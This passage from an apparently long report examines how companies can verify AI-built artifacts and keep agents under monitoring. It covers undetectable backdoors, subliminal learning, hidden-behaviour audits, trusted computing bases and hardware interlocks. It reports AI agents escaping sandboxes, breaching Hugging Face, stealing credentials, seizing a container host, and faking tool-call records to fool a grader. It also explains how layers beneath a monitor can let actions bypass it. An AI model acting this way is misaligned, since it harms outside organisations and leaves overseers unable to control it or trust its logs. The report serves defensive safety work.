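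David A. Wheeler later developed a test for this. Programmers compile the suspect compiler's source code with a second, unrelated compiler, then use the result to compile the same source again. If the suspect compiler matches its source code and compilation is repeatable, the final file will be identical to the suspect compiler. The test assumes that the second compiler does not contain the same alteration. A match shows only that the suspect compiler corresponds to its source code, so somebody still has to read that code.

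### How well AI systems find planted faults in programs

AI agents can do some of the analysis when a program's source code is unavailable. In *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries*, Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026) describe a test built by the company Quesma. They planted backdoors, hidden functions that give an outsider control, in open-source network programs such as web servers. They gave AI agents the compiled files and free decompilers. In most tasks, an agent had to report the exact location of the backdoor.

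Claude Opus 4.5 found one backdoor within five minutes. A search for suspicious words turned up nothing, so it listed the outside functions that the program's libraries used. It noticed one that runs system commands and traced it to the backdoor. Claude Opus 4.6 missed a backdoor that Grabowski and colleagues call embarrassingly obvious. It found the right function and saw that it ran commands, but assumed this was normal for the program and never checked where the commands came from. Whether such behaviour is normal depends on what the program is for, which a compiled file doesn't record.

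In Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, a running table of results, the best score for detecting backdoors rises from 21% for a model released in March 2025 to 49% for one released in February 2026. Much stronger models have appeared since, so 49% is probably out of date. However, a skilled person could have spotted these backdoors fairly easily, and Grabowski and colleagues left out Go programs because the free decompilers couldn't handle them.

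False alarms were common too. Grabowski and colleagues found that models reported faults in clean files 28% of the time. In the running table, Gemini 3.1 Pro found 49% of backdoors with a false-alarm rate of 17%. Among 1,000 files with one backdoor, a checker with those rates would flag about 170 clean files and have roughly an even chance of flagging the bad one. GPT-5.2 Codex found 46% with no false alarms, which would be far more useful if the result held up. But the benchmark has only 33 tasks, not all of which include clean files, so by the 3/n rule the model's true false-alarm rate could still be 9% or more.

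Agents may do better with source code. In *AttackonCTF* (2026), AI detectors found 75–83% of the faults planted in readable hardware designs. But those detectors had the original designs or related reference material, so they may have found faults partly by comparing versions. A company that receives a new program has no clean version to compare it with.

### Hidden behaviour that efficient inspection cannot find

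Each instruction in a compiled program has a fixed meaning, but a single weight in a neural network usually has no meaning that anyone can state, and a large network has billions of weights. An inspector can run the network, record its activations (the numbers it computes internally), or compare its weights with those of another network.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The model is accurate on applications the bank kept aside for testing, but the firm may still have built in a secret way to get any application approved. The bank's tests would miss it because only inputs that almost never turn up by chance trigger it.

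Goldwasser and colleagues proved that more thorough inspection can also fail, assuming, as cryptographers do, that no computer can solve certain mathematical problems in a reasonable time. Under this assumption, a dishonest trainer can hide such behaviour in any classifier, and no efficient inspector who can only query the classifier will find an input that reveals it. For some simple kinds of network, an efficient inspector cannot tell the altered version from an honest one even with the weights and the training data.

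The result shows what a dishonest trainer could do, but it doesn't measure how often hidden behaviour occurs. The proof for inspectors with full access doesn't cover large language models. But *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) cites later work that extends the proof to image models and, for one class of deep networks, to inspectors with unlimited computing power.

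The trainer in these proofs can control the training process or set the weights directly. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) instead considers hidden behaviour that enters a model only through the labels on its training examples. The attacker can't use those labels to teach the model a rule for when to misbehave if the rule is too hard to learn from examples, and if it can be learned, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn it too by running the same training.

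Kaneko tested this on four language models. The models learned a simple secret rule with 86–94% accuracy, and defenders reconstructed it with 85–93% accuracy. With a much harder rule, neither the models nor the defenders did better than guessing. To reconstruct a rule, a defender needs examples of inputs that trigger the behaviour, and someone who has just received a file usually has none. Kaneko obtained usable examples with an existing search method, but the method became less reliable as the rules grew more complex.

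This is a reason for a company whose AI agents build other models to keep control of training. If an agent delivers finished weights, the company cannot assume that any inspection would find what is hidden in them. If the agent supplies only labelled examples, and the company chooses the starting weights and random numbers and runs the training itself, the company is closer to the position of Kaneko's defender. The positions still differ because the agent could tailor the examples as well as their labels.

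### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Reading the training data is not always enough either. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure. Researchers tell one model, the teacher, that it loves cats, and have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any output that contains anything else and train a second copy of the model, the student, on the rest. The student often becomes more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal, although its training data never mentioned cats.

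Cloud and colleagues found the effect only when the teacher and student started from the same base model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between the models OLMo and Qwen in either direction. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found transfer between different small models, but it was much weaker. When the teacher and student were copies of one model, 97% of students showed a stronger preference than any student in the comparison group, typically by 35 percentage points. When they had different starting weights and had seen their original training data in a different order, only 19% did, typically by less than one point.

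The effect can also be fragile. Nief and colleagues trained a student model on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves. In the best case, the student mentioned wolves in 98% of its answers when the test prompt began with the instruction used in training, but in only 13% without it. The rate before training was 9%. They found no transfer when training adjusted all the student's weights instead of a small added set, though Tang and colleagues did find some in a small model.

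A company could easily meet these conditions by accident, since it may well use one version of a model to produce training data for the next. A reviewer who read that data would see only numbers. Tang and colleagues replaced the numbers with random ones that occurred equally often, and in one family of models this preserved 40–92% of the effect. Testing the student for the teacher's trait may not be enough, because *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a student can acquire a related trait more strongly. Training records should therefore identify which model produced each batch of data.

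Most of this evidence concerns harmless preferences, but *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites research in which backdoors passed between models in a similar way.

### What auditors find in trained models

Auditors can often find hidden behaviour, even though no method is guaranteed to. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of a language model to have a hidden behaviour, such as inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia in policy discussions, and not to admit it. An AI agent then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour.

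At least one guess was right in 35.5% of attempts. The best extra tool, which had another model write many varied passages for the suspect model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. On the hardest group of models, the average across all tools was only 22.2%. Tools that read or changed the model's activations did worse than the best prompting tools. Sometimes the agent had the right evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. For example, it read descriptions of a model growing steadily more enthusiastic and decided that the model was flattering the user.

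The agent ran on a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, so a stronger one might do better. Tools are also improving, and *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that a better way of pushing a model's activations towards honesty raised the discovery rate from 42–44% to 83–91%, though only on models from the easier half of the benchmark. But every model in AuditBench has a hidden behaviour, so these success rates don't measure how often an auditor would wrongly flag a model that has none.

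*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) uses training to test whether a model already has a suspected behaviour. The model is trained on examples of the behaviour while only a small share of its trainable weights can change. A model that already has the behaviour tends to learn it faster. For example, Qwen3.6 sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. With 5% of the weights free to change, it learned to do this 64% as strongly as with all of them free, while two behaviours it wasn't known to have didn't appear at all. The auditor doesn't need to know when the behaviour occurs, but does need to suspect it. Kane and colleagues have not compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

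Khilar's method searches for a backdoor's trigger, the phrase that sets off a hidden behaviour, without running the suspect model. It measures how strongly the changes in the model's weights affect each word or word fragment, compared with the changes in a few clean models. In all 14 ordinary cases, the top candidate out of about 50,000 was part of the real trigger. But the main tests used models with fewer than 500 million parameters, and a trainer who knows the method can defeat it without weakening the backdoor. Khilar quotes a similar finding from the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme, that weight analysis works best on smaller models and degrades on large, complex ones.

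Other methods run the suspect model to search for triggers. The best one that Khilar cites detected 36 of 41 models with hidden behaviour and raised no false alarms.

Some methods can narrow an auditor's search for the trigger of a hidden behaviour without finding the exact trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a model whose trigger was a marker containing the word "deployment". The method's top suggestions included "you are now deployed", which is similar to the trigger but did not set off the behaviour.

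Engineers may find a trigger without being able to remove the behaviour it sets off. *LLM Forensics* (2026) found internal features that detected a trigger almost perfectly but did not necessarily control what the model did next. After Khilar reset all the weights the method had examined, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. Rejecting a file that tests positive is therefore safer than trying to repair it.

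### Why a good average says little about rare inputs

A learned controller, such as the one that shapes the plasma in a fusion reactor, is usually much smaller than a language model and has fewer inputs. Engineers mostly judge these controllers by their average performance, which can hide the failures that matter most.

Suppose one robot places patients slightly off-centre in 1% of lifts, and another drops the patient in one lift out of 10,000 but does the rest perfectly. The second robot has the better success rate. Training can produce a controller like the second because it usually rewards average performance. A situation that makes up a millionth of the training has almost no effect on the average, so the network may never learn to handle it.

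At 50 commands a second, rare situations come up often. One that occurs once in ten million commands will arise about every 56 hours on a single robot, and every 200 seconds across a fleet of 1,000. Such situations may also be more common in use than in testing, because a controller's own small errors can take the machine into unfamiliar positions, as happened when a filter pushed the robot arms off their usual path.

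### Replacing a controller with a decision tree

Engineers can sometimes replace the network with a controller they can read, instead of inspecting the network itself. In policy extraction, they run the network in many situations, record its commands, and train a simpler controller to imitate them. The simpler controller may be a decision tree, which applies a series of tests, such as whether the wall is closer than half a metre, and each path through the tests ends with a command.

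Take the earlier robot approaching a wall, and suppose a network has learned to set its speed in metres per second to twice the distance in metres. A cautious tree with four endings could imitate it like this:

| Distance to the wall | Speed |
|---|---|
| Under 0.25 m | 0 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 m | 0.5 m/s |
| 0.5 to 0.75 m | 1.0 m/s |
| 0.75 m or more | 1.5 m/s |

A reviewer can check all four rules in a minute, and the rules cover every distance, however rare. But the robot now stops about 25 cm from the wall, while the network would have brought it much closer. With 100 equal steps over the first metre, it would stop about 1 cm away, but the reviewer would have to read about 100 rules. The number of rules can grow very quickly with more inputs. Dividing each of a seven-joint arm's 14 state variables into four ranges gives about 268 million combinations, although a good tree would merge many of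 them.

In 2018, Osbert Bastani, Yewen Pu and Armando Solar-Lezama introduced VIPER, a method for extracting decision trees from neural networks. They used it to build a tree that provably never loses a simplified version of the game Pong, and another that provably keeps a pole balanced on a cart. Both performed as well as the original networks. These tasks have only a few inputs with clear meanings, such as a position or a speed. A tree that tested individual camera pixels would be no easier to understand than a network, so a robot that works from images would still need a network to recognise objects.

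Engineers also have to run the tree in place of the network. If they inspect the tree but keep running the network, they learn little about how the network handles rare inputs, because the two were compared mostly on common ones. Even if the tree and network agreed on 99.9% of commands, they would differ about once every 20 seconds at 50 commands a second. Replacing the network may also remove hidden behaviour that never appeared in the recorded examples. Theory is also more encouraging for trees. Khilar cites a proof that a defender can protect a decision tree using only its structure, without testing it.

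### Source code, rebuilding, proofs and confinement

Source code describes what a program will do, unless the compiler adds behavior that the source doesn't show, as Thompson warned, while training records describe how a company made a model. The subliminal learning experiments show that an expert can read all the training data without seeing what the model will learn from it. Investigators can still use the records to trace a fault to a particular batch of data or to the model that generated it.

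Rebuilding works well for programs with reproducible builds. For a large model, it means paying for the training again, and the weights can still differ slightly even when everyone is honest, because of small differences in how graphics processors add numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss having the trainer prove that it followed the agreed procedure. The proof would also have to cover the random numbers used in training, and producing it takes considerably more work than the training itself. This could suit a customer who only rents computing power. It is much harder to use when the trainer also supplies the expertise, because there may be no agreed procedure to check.

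A company could spot-check the training instead. Suppose it saves the model 1,000 times during training and repeats 30 of the stages between saved versions, chosen at random. It would have about a 96% chance of repeating at least one altered stage if someone had tampered with a tenth of them, but only a 3% chance if someone had tampered with just one.

Proofs give the strongest assurance where engineers can obtain them. With current tools, that may be possible for many learned controllers but not for large language models.

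Confinement doesn't require anyone to understand the file. An operating system can run a compiled program with access to one directory and no network, and a safety filter can limit a controller's commands. Any attempt to reach anything outside those limits is then a separate action, which a monitor may be able to block. But confinement doesn't help when the permitted output is harmful. A program that calculates drug doses could give one patient in 100,000 a fatal dose without any network access. Users would need an independent check on the answer, such as a maximum dose for the patient's weight, though a dose below that maximum could still be wrong.

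Confinement is therefore the best starting point for most artifacts, and inspection is an additional way to catch faults. If a file's permitted output could kill someone, a company has good reason to require a readable program, a small controller with a proof, or a reliable independent check on each output.

### What would show that inspection is enough

A convincing test would mix clean and altered files and give inspectors no hint about which were altered or what to look for. People who know the inspection methods should design the alterations, and the files should be as large as those companies use. By the 3/n rule, inspectors would have to examine 300 altered files without missing one to support a claim that they miss fewer than 1%. They would also need to examine 3,000 clean files without a false alarm to support a false-alarm rate below one in 1,000. If their error rates were at those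 limits and one file in 1,000 were harmful, about half of the files they flagged would be harmful, a workload people could handle.

None of the tests described here comes close to these numbers. Even a perfect score would apply only to alterations like the ones tested, because Goldwasser and colleagues proved that some trainers can hide behaviour from every efficient inspector. A company would also need evidence that nobody with that much control over the training had a reason to hide behaviour this way.

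## Whether every action passes the monitor when an AI has infrastructure or hardware access

An operating system can confine a program to one directory only if the program cannot change the operating system. Most programs have no need to change it. But companies now use AI agents to administer servers, write the software that controls devices and run laboratory equipment, and this work can bring an agent close to the parts of a computer that restrict it.

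An agent that gains control of a layer beneath its monitor can bypass a check, and its actions may also be unobservable, because the monitor receives only the data that layer passes to it.

### The layers beneath a monitor

Suppose a monitor has to stop an agent from deleting a company's backups. The monitor runs as an ordinary application on a server, and it relies on everything below it:

| Layer | Its ordinary job | What the monitor needs from it |
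|---|---|---|
| Operating system | Shares memory, files and network connections among programs | To keep the agent out of the monitor's memory and pass on each command accurately |
| Hypervisor | Runs several operating systems on one machine | To keep the other systems from altering this one |
| Firmware | Starts the machine and loads the layers above | To load the genuine hypervisor and operating system |
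| Management controller | Lets administrators restart or reinstall the server remotely, even when it is off | To obey only authorised administrators |
| Devices with direct memory access | Read and write memory without going through the main processor, as network cards and graphics processors do | To stay out of the monitor's memory |

If altered firmware loads an altered operating system, even a monitor with no bugs can fail. For example, it could allow a command to list the backups, and the operating system could delete them instead. More careful checks by the monitor can't detect the deletion, because it relies on the operating system to report what happened.

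The trusted computing base is all the hardware, firmware and software that must work correctly for a security rule to hold. For the rule "this agent never deletes the backups", it consists of the monitor and everything in the table. It does not include the agent's model, since the rule should hold whatever the model does. The base changes with the rule. For example, if the company also keeps a copy on a tape in a locked cupboard, the rule "some backup survives" depends mainly on the cupboard.

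A larger base gives a rule more ways to fail. Suppose the monitor and the five layers each have a 1% chance in a given year of containing a flaw that the agent finds and uses. If the flaws are independent, the chance that at least one lets the agent through is:

1 − 0.99⁶ ≈ 5.9%

Making the monitor perfect would reduce this only to 4.9%.

### Work that takes agents to these layers

Some of this work began with agents proposing changes that people could read before they took effect. In May 2025, Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, a system that uses language models to write and improve programs, had found a scheduling rule that recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. AlphaEvolve also proposed a simplification to an arithmetic circuit in one of Google's AI chips. STRATUS, the cloud-repair system described earlier, goes further and acts on running services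 itself.

AI agents are also gaining control of laboratory and factory equipment. In 2026, Anthropic released a research preview of the Model Hardware Standard, a shared way for agents to operate devices such as microscopes, robotic arms and machines that dispense liquids. Each device has a driver, software that translates simple commands such as "set temperature" into instructions the device can follow. At Carnegie Mellon University, an agent used the standard to coordinate instruments attached to three incompatible computers, and researchers ran drug-dose experiments about three times faster than before. QuEra, which makes quantum computers, gave an agent control over parts of a laser system. The agent developed a controller that restores the laser's required frequency 99.3% of the time without human help.

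These accounts of early projects come from the developer and its partners, so they are better evidence of what people are trying than of how safely it works. Anthropic acknowledges that experts still have to supervise Claude. Genentech's researchers, for example, had to explain to Claude that foam in the samples was causing errors it had mistaken for software bugs.

When a device must move faster than the agent can reason, the agent can write a script that issues many driver commands on its own. In one test, Claude learned to align a laser by trial and error and then packaged the procedure as a single command. A monitor that checks tool calls would have only one call to check, however many adjustments the command made.

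The driver also produces a file describing the device and the safety limits it will enforce. A user can supply this information directly or in conversation with an agent. This is convenient, but an agent that can edit the driver can also edit the limits, so the driver is then not part of the trusted computing base.

### What the monitors recorded before the Hugging Face breach

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were working on hacking exercises in sandboxes with no direct internet access. They got out through flaws in an internal service that installed software packages and could reach the internet. Although the service's main job was to deliver packages, it was part of the trusted computing base for the rule "these agents cannot reach the internet", because a flaw in it was enough to break the rule.

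OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) shows that people and monitors noticed parts of this well before the breach:

| Date | What they noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July response did not grasp the significance of the messages |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged scanning inside the research network | Responders traced it to the exercises, and on-call staff advised that they need not stop the run |
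| 5 July | An alert followed the collapse of the package service under the agents' activity | Responders found that someone had gained administrator control, shut the service down and rebuilt it |
| 19 July | The monitoring tool flagged unusual requests involving the service's accounts | Staff began stopping the exercises and linked the activity to Hugging Face the next day |

OpenAI resumed the exercises on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again early on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuilt service came online, and began extracting secrets from Hugging Face on 11 July. Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July and disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI's next alert came more than 11 days after the agents regained internet access.

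That alert concerned an attack on OpenAI's own systems, not the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI connected the two attacks partly because Hugging Face had already replaced two of the stolen credentials that OpenAI found. Hugging Face's investigation had also found the address of OpenAI's package service. Hugging Face's records therefore helped establish what OpenAI's agents had done.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed some warnings and failed to act on others. On 27 June the monitoring tool was right and responders correctly identified the source, so a better-placed monitor would not have helped unless it could stop the run by itself. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that staff had not yet understood what the messages and the internet access meant for containment.

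The events of 19 July come closer to a failure at a level below the monitor. The alert arrived at 12:03 UTC. By 14:43, agents were using stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's own sensors. At 15:59, nearly four hours after the alert, they gained control of a machine running the containers that were meant to hold them.

### A complete record that was partly false

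Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI's offices examining the agents' behaviour. Their *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* found that about 7% of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained tool calls that did not match what had actually run. All the examples the researchers saw were small tests, and the agents' reasoning showed that they wanted to fool an automatic grader, not people.

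OpenAI, by contrast, says in its technical report that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two findings are hard to reconcile unless OpenAI means a different set of logs. The outside finding deserves more weight because it describes specific mismatches in the transcripts, though the researchers had AI models do much of the reading and warn that these models were often unreliable. The researchers think the true share is probably somewhat higher than 7%.

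Even a small test of this kind raises a serious problem for checks before execution. A monitor could read, allow and log a harmless command while the machine did something else, and the log would still have no gaps.

The outside review did not cover the most serious failure, the 19 July attack on OpenAI's own cluster, or the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, so the public account of both comes from OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the researchers to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues give a formal start date of 26 June, but nearly all the transcripts they read were from 7 July or later.

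### Open boundaries and unwatched routes

The three incidents Anthropic disclosed on 30 July had a simpler cause. An outside organisation's test environment had internet access that nobody intended. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out that the models did not need to break out of anything. Their instructions also wrongly described the environment as having no internet access.

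Anthropic found the cases during a review prompted by OpenAI's disclosure. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) dates the faulty tests back to April, so discovery may have taken about three months. Anthropic watched some high-risk tests live, but for most it only ran automated reviews of sampled transcripts afterwards.

In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet. The testers had deliberately given it internet access, so the network boundary worked as configured.

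Each failure calls for a different remedy:

| Incident | What failed | What would have addressed it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents reach Hugging Face | Flaws in a shared service, and warnings that did not stop the run | A second barrier outside the service, and an automatic stop |
| OpenAI's agents take over a host on 19 July | Isolation beneath the containers | Stronger isolation and a monitor on other hardware |
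| Anthropic's three cases | A boundary left open by mistake | A test of the boundary before each run |
| The UK institute's test | No effective check on actions through a permitted route | Live checking of that route |

Operators could have reduced the problems in three of the four rows with ordinary engineering, without waiting for better defences against agents that control the machine they run on. Secure hardware would have done little about an internet connection that someone left open.

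### What the companies changed

OpenAI removed the package service from its research sandboxes. It now requires high-risk code to run in separate virtual machines behind two independent layers of network control, and it is adding sensors to the host machines. It also extended its automated monitoring of models' reasoning, which had focused on internal coding, to research runs.

OpenAI's new response rule may matter more. If staff receive an urgent alert and cannot show within 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the activity. On 27 June, this rule would have favoured stopping the run, because the alert was true. On 19 July, if the alert had counted as urgent, staff would have been expected to pause by about 12:35, two hours before the agents began reading the stored secrets. OpenAI is also building a way to end a test automatically if nobody responds.

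Anthropic installed a classifier that blocks an attempted escape before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The company now asks outside testers to verify the network settings before every test, keep access keys outside the sandbox and have the model try to escape under close supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox. It also asks them to confirm that the exercises have solutions, since agents given impossible tasks tend to look for workarounds. OpenAI's records support this last request. Of the 898 exercises, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these accounted for 93% of the exercises that agents discussed with one another.

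When Anthropic reviewed its recent internal tests, it found no case of a model breaking out of its sandbox to reach an outside system, although models had used several misconfigurations. Monitoring still has to cope with behaviour that developers don't expect. In its later assessment of the incidents, Anthropic acknowledges that its checks before release gave no warning of misconduct this severe.

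### Restricting devices and checking what the machine loaded

A device with direct memory access can read or overwrite a monitor's memory without running a command that the monitor could inspect. Many processors contain a unit that prevents this by restricting each device to a list of memory regions. A network card, for example, can then reach only its own buffers. But the operating system or hypervisor writes the list, so the protection holds only while that software is secure.

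Measured boot creates a record of what a machine loads when it starts. Before one component starts the next, it calculates a fingerprint of it, called a hash, and sends this to a security chip. The chip combines the new hash with the value it already holds:

new value = H(old value ‖ H(component))

H is the hash function, and ‖ means that one piece of data follows the other. Changing any component, or the order in which the components load, changes the final value. Software can add to the record but cannot reset the value without restarting the machine.

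In remote attestation, another computer sends the chip a new random number. The chip signs this number together with its recorded value, using a key that never leaves the chip. The random number prevents the machine from replaying an old answer. If the chip and the first piece of firmware are trustworthy, a valid signature on a value that matches the approved one means the machine loaded the approved software.

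Attestation doesn't establish that the software is free of flaws, or that nobody has altered it in memory since it started. In the case of OpenAI's package service, the agents first used flaws in the genuine program, so a check of its fingerprint would have found nothing wrong. Attestation would be more useful against an agent that installed altered firmware and waited for a restart.

### Keeping control and records out of the agent's reach

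Companies can put management controllers on a separate network that ordinary programs cannot reach. An agent that takes over a server's operating system then has no connection to the controllers of other servers. This is harder to do for an agent whose job is to reinstall those servers. A broker can accept a few narrow requests from the agent, such as "restart server 12", without giving it the controller's password, but each type of request the broker accepts is another route to guard.

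Logs need similar separation. In a hash chain, each entry contains a hash of everything before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ recordᵢ)

If someone changes the second record in a log of a thousand, every later hash changes too. This isn't enough on its own, because an agent that controls the log can recalculate the whole chain. The company therefore sends the latest hash to a separate computer, say once a minute, so the agent can rewrite at most the last minute of records without leaving a mismatch.

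A protected log can still contain false entries. A hash chain over the altered tool calls in the transcripts would have proved that nobody changed the entries afterwards, but not that the recorded commands had run. The component that runs a command has to record it, and the agent must be unable to replace that component.

Monitoring on separate hardware avoids some of this dependence. A device on the network cable can record every connection that leaves a server, whatever the server's operating system reports. If it can also cut connections, it can again block actions that use that cable. It cannot detect the agent deleting a file inside the server, and encryption may hide what the agent sends, but it can still record the destination and the amount of data. The device also needs its own credentials and administrators, because otherwise an agent that steals one set of passwords may control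 both machines.

### Therac-25 and physical interlocks

Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25, a radiation machine for treating cancer made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, gave six patients massive overdoses. At least three died as a result. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner reconstructed the accidents in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993).

The Therac-25 could treat patients with a weak electron beam or with X-rays. To make X-rays, it needed an electron beam about 100 times stronger, with a metal target and a filter between the beam and the patient. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits that prevented the strong beam from firing unless the target and filter were in place. The Therac-25 relied on software instead.

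In Tyler, Texas, an operator corrected the treatment type quickly, and a timing error left the machine with settings from both types. The beam overwhelmed the dose sensors, which gave a low reading, so the screen indicated too little radiation when the patient had received roughly 100 times the prescribed dose. A counter that returned to zero after every 256 steps caused a later accident in Yakima, Washington. When the counter was at zero, the software skipped its check of whether the equipment was in position.

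The Therac-20 turned out to have the same timing error, but the error only blew fuses and did not overdose patients, because the machine's protective circuits did not depend on the software. This is about as close to a controlled comparison as accident reports provide, and it shows why a physical interlock should be independent of the program it guards. Atomic Energy of Canada eventually added independent hardware protection to the Therac-25.

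Agents that operate laboratory equipment need the same separation. The Next Web's *Anthropic tests a new standard for Claude* describes a new hardware standard that can store limits on a robotic arm's speed and angles. It also notes that the EU's Machinery Regulation will start to cover AI-based safety functions on 20 January 2027. A stored limit guards against mistakes, but it is still software. For a heater that should never exceed 120°C, a fuse that melts at that temperature will cut the power even if an agent has rewritten the driver, the operating system and the log.

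An interlock, like the safety filters described earlier, can't evaluate what an action means, so it wouldn't stop an agent from dispensing the wrong drug at a safe temperature. Someone with access to the machine can also bypass the interlock by hand.

### Whether the protected core can stay small

Defenders of the checkpoint view can accept that ordinary operating systems are too large to trust and put the check in a small core beneath them instead. The best evidence that this is possible is seL4, an operating-system core with about 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues published a mathematical proof that its C code behaves as its specification requires. The Linux kernel has more than 30 million lines, though any one machine runs only part of it. If one line in 50,000 contained an exploitable flaw, seL4 would have about 0.2 such flaws on average and the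 full Linux kernel at least 600.

The proof took about 20 person-years and assumed that the processor worked correctly and that devices with direct memory access were disabled or trustworthy. Even a proven core therefore depends on hardware that the proof doesn't cover. In 2018, researchers disclosed that many processors let ordinary programs read memory that the operating system was supposed to protect.

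Keeping the core small may be harder than building it. Users want it to support new devices, remote repairs and shared services, and each addition may be reasonable. For example, OpenAI gave its sandboxes a package service as a safety measure, so that agents could install software without contacting the internet directly. OpenAI's technical report warns that several unrelated changes over days or weeks can combine to open a gap. An agent that writes firmware or drivers adds to the difficulty because its ordinary work may change the core.

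The claim that a small core can restore complete mediation is most convincing for narrow rules. A small device at the edge of a network can plausibly guarantee that no data leaves by cable without passing through it. But it may be unable to read that data, and it doesn't monitor what happens inside the network, so it can't guarantee that every harmful action passes a useful check. The core can therefore cover a few well-defined routes, provided that engineers keep agents from changing it, and the company has to rely on other safeguards for everything else.

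### A test with an independent record

Engineers could test whether every action passes the monitor on a cluster of servers with a small protected core. For six months, agents would do the company's real administrative work, including updating drivers and replacing failed machines. Separate hardware would record every network connection and every command to a physical device. Engineers would then search that record for actions with no matching decision in the monitor's log.

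They would also give a hostile test team full control of every layer above the core and have it try to act without the monitor's approval. These trials should include planted misconfigurations, because even if the core withstands sophisticated attacks, an open connection may let actions bypass it. By the 3/n rule, 3,000 independent trials in which no action bypassed the monitor would support a claim that fewer than one in 1,000 attacks like those tested would succeed. An agent that found a new method could succeed more often.

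The engineers would need to publish the size of the trusted computing base at the start and end, along with every exception they made so that agents could finish their work. The claim would gain strong support if no action bypassed the monitor, the trusted computing base stayed small and the agents completed nearly all their tasks. If the trusted computing base doubled, or the agents could do only a tenth of the work without exceptions, complete mediation would be possible only by giving up most of the work that agents were given this access to do.
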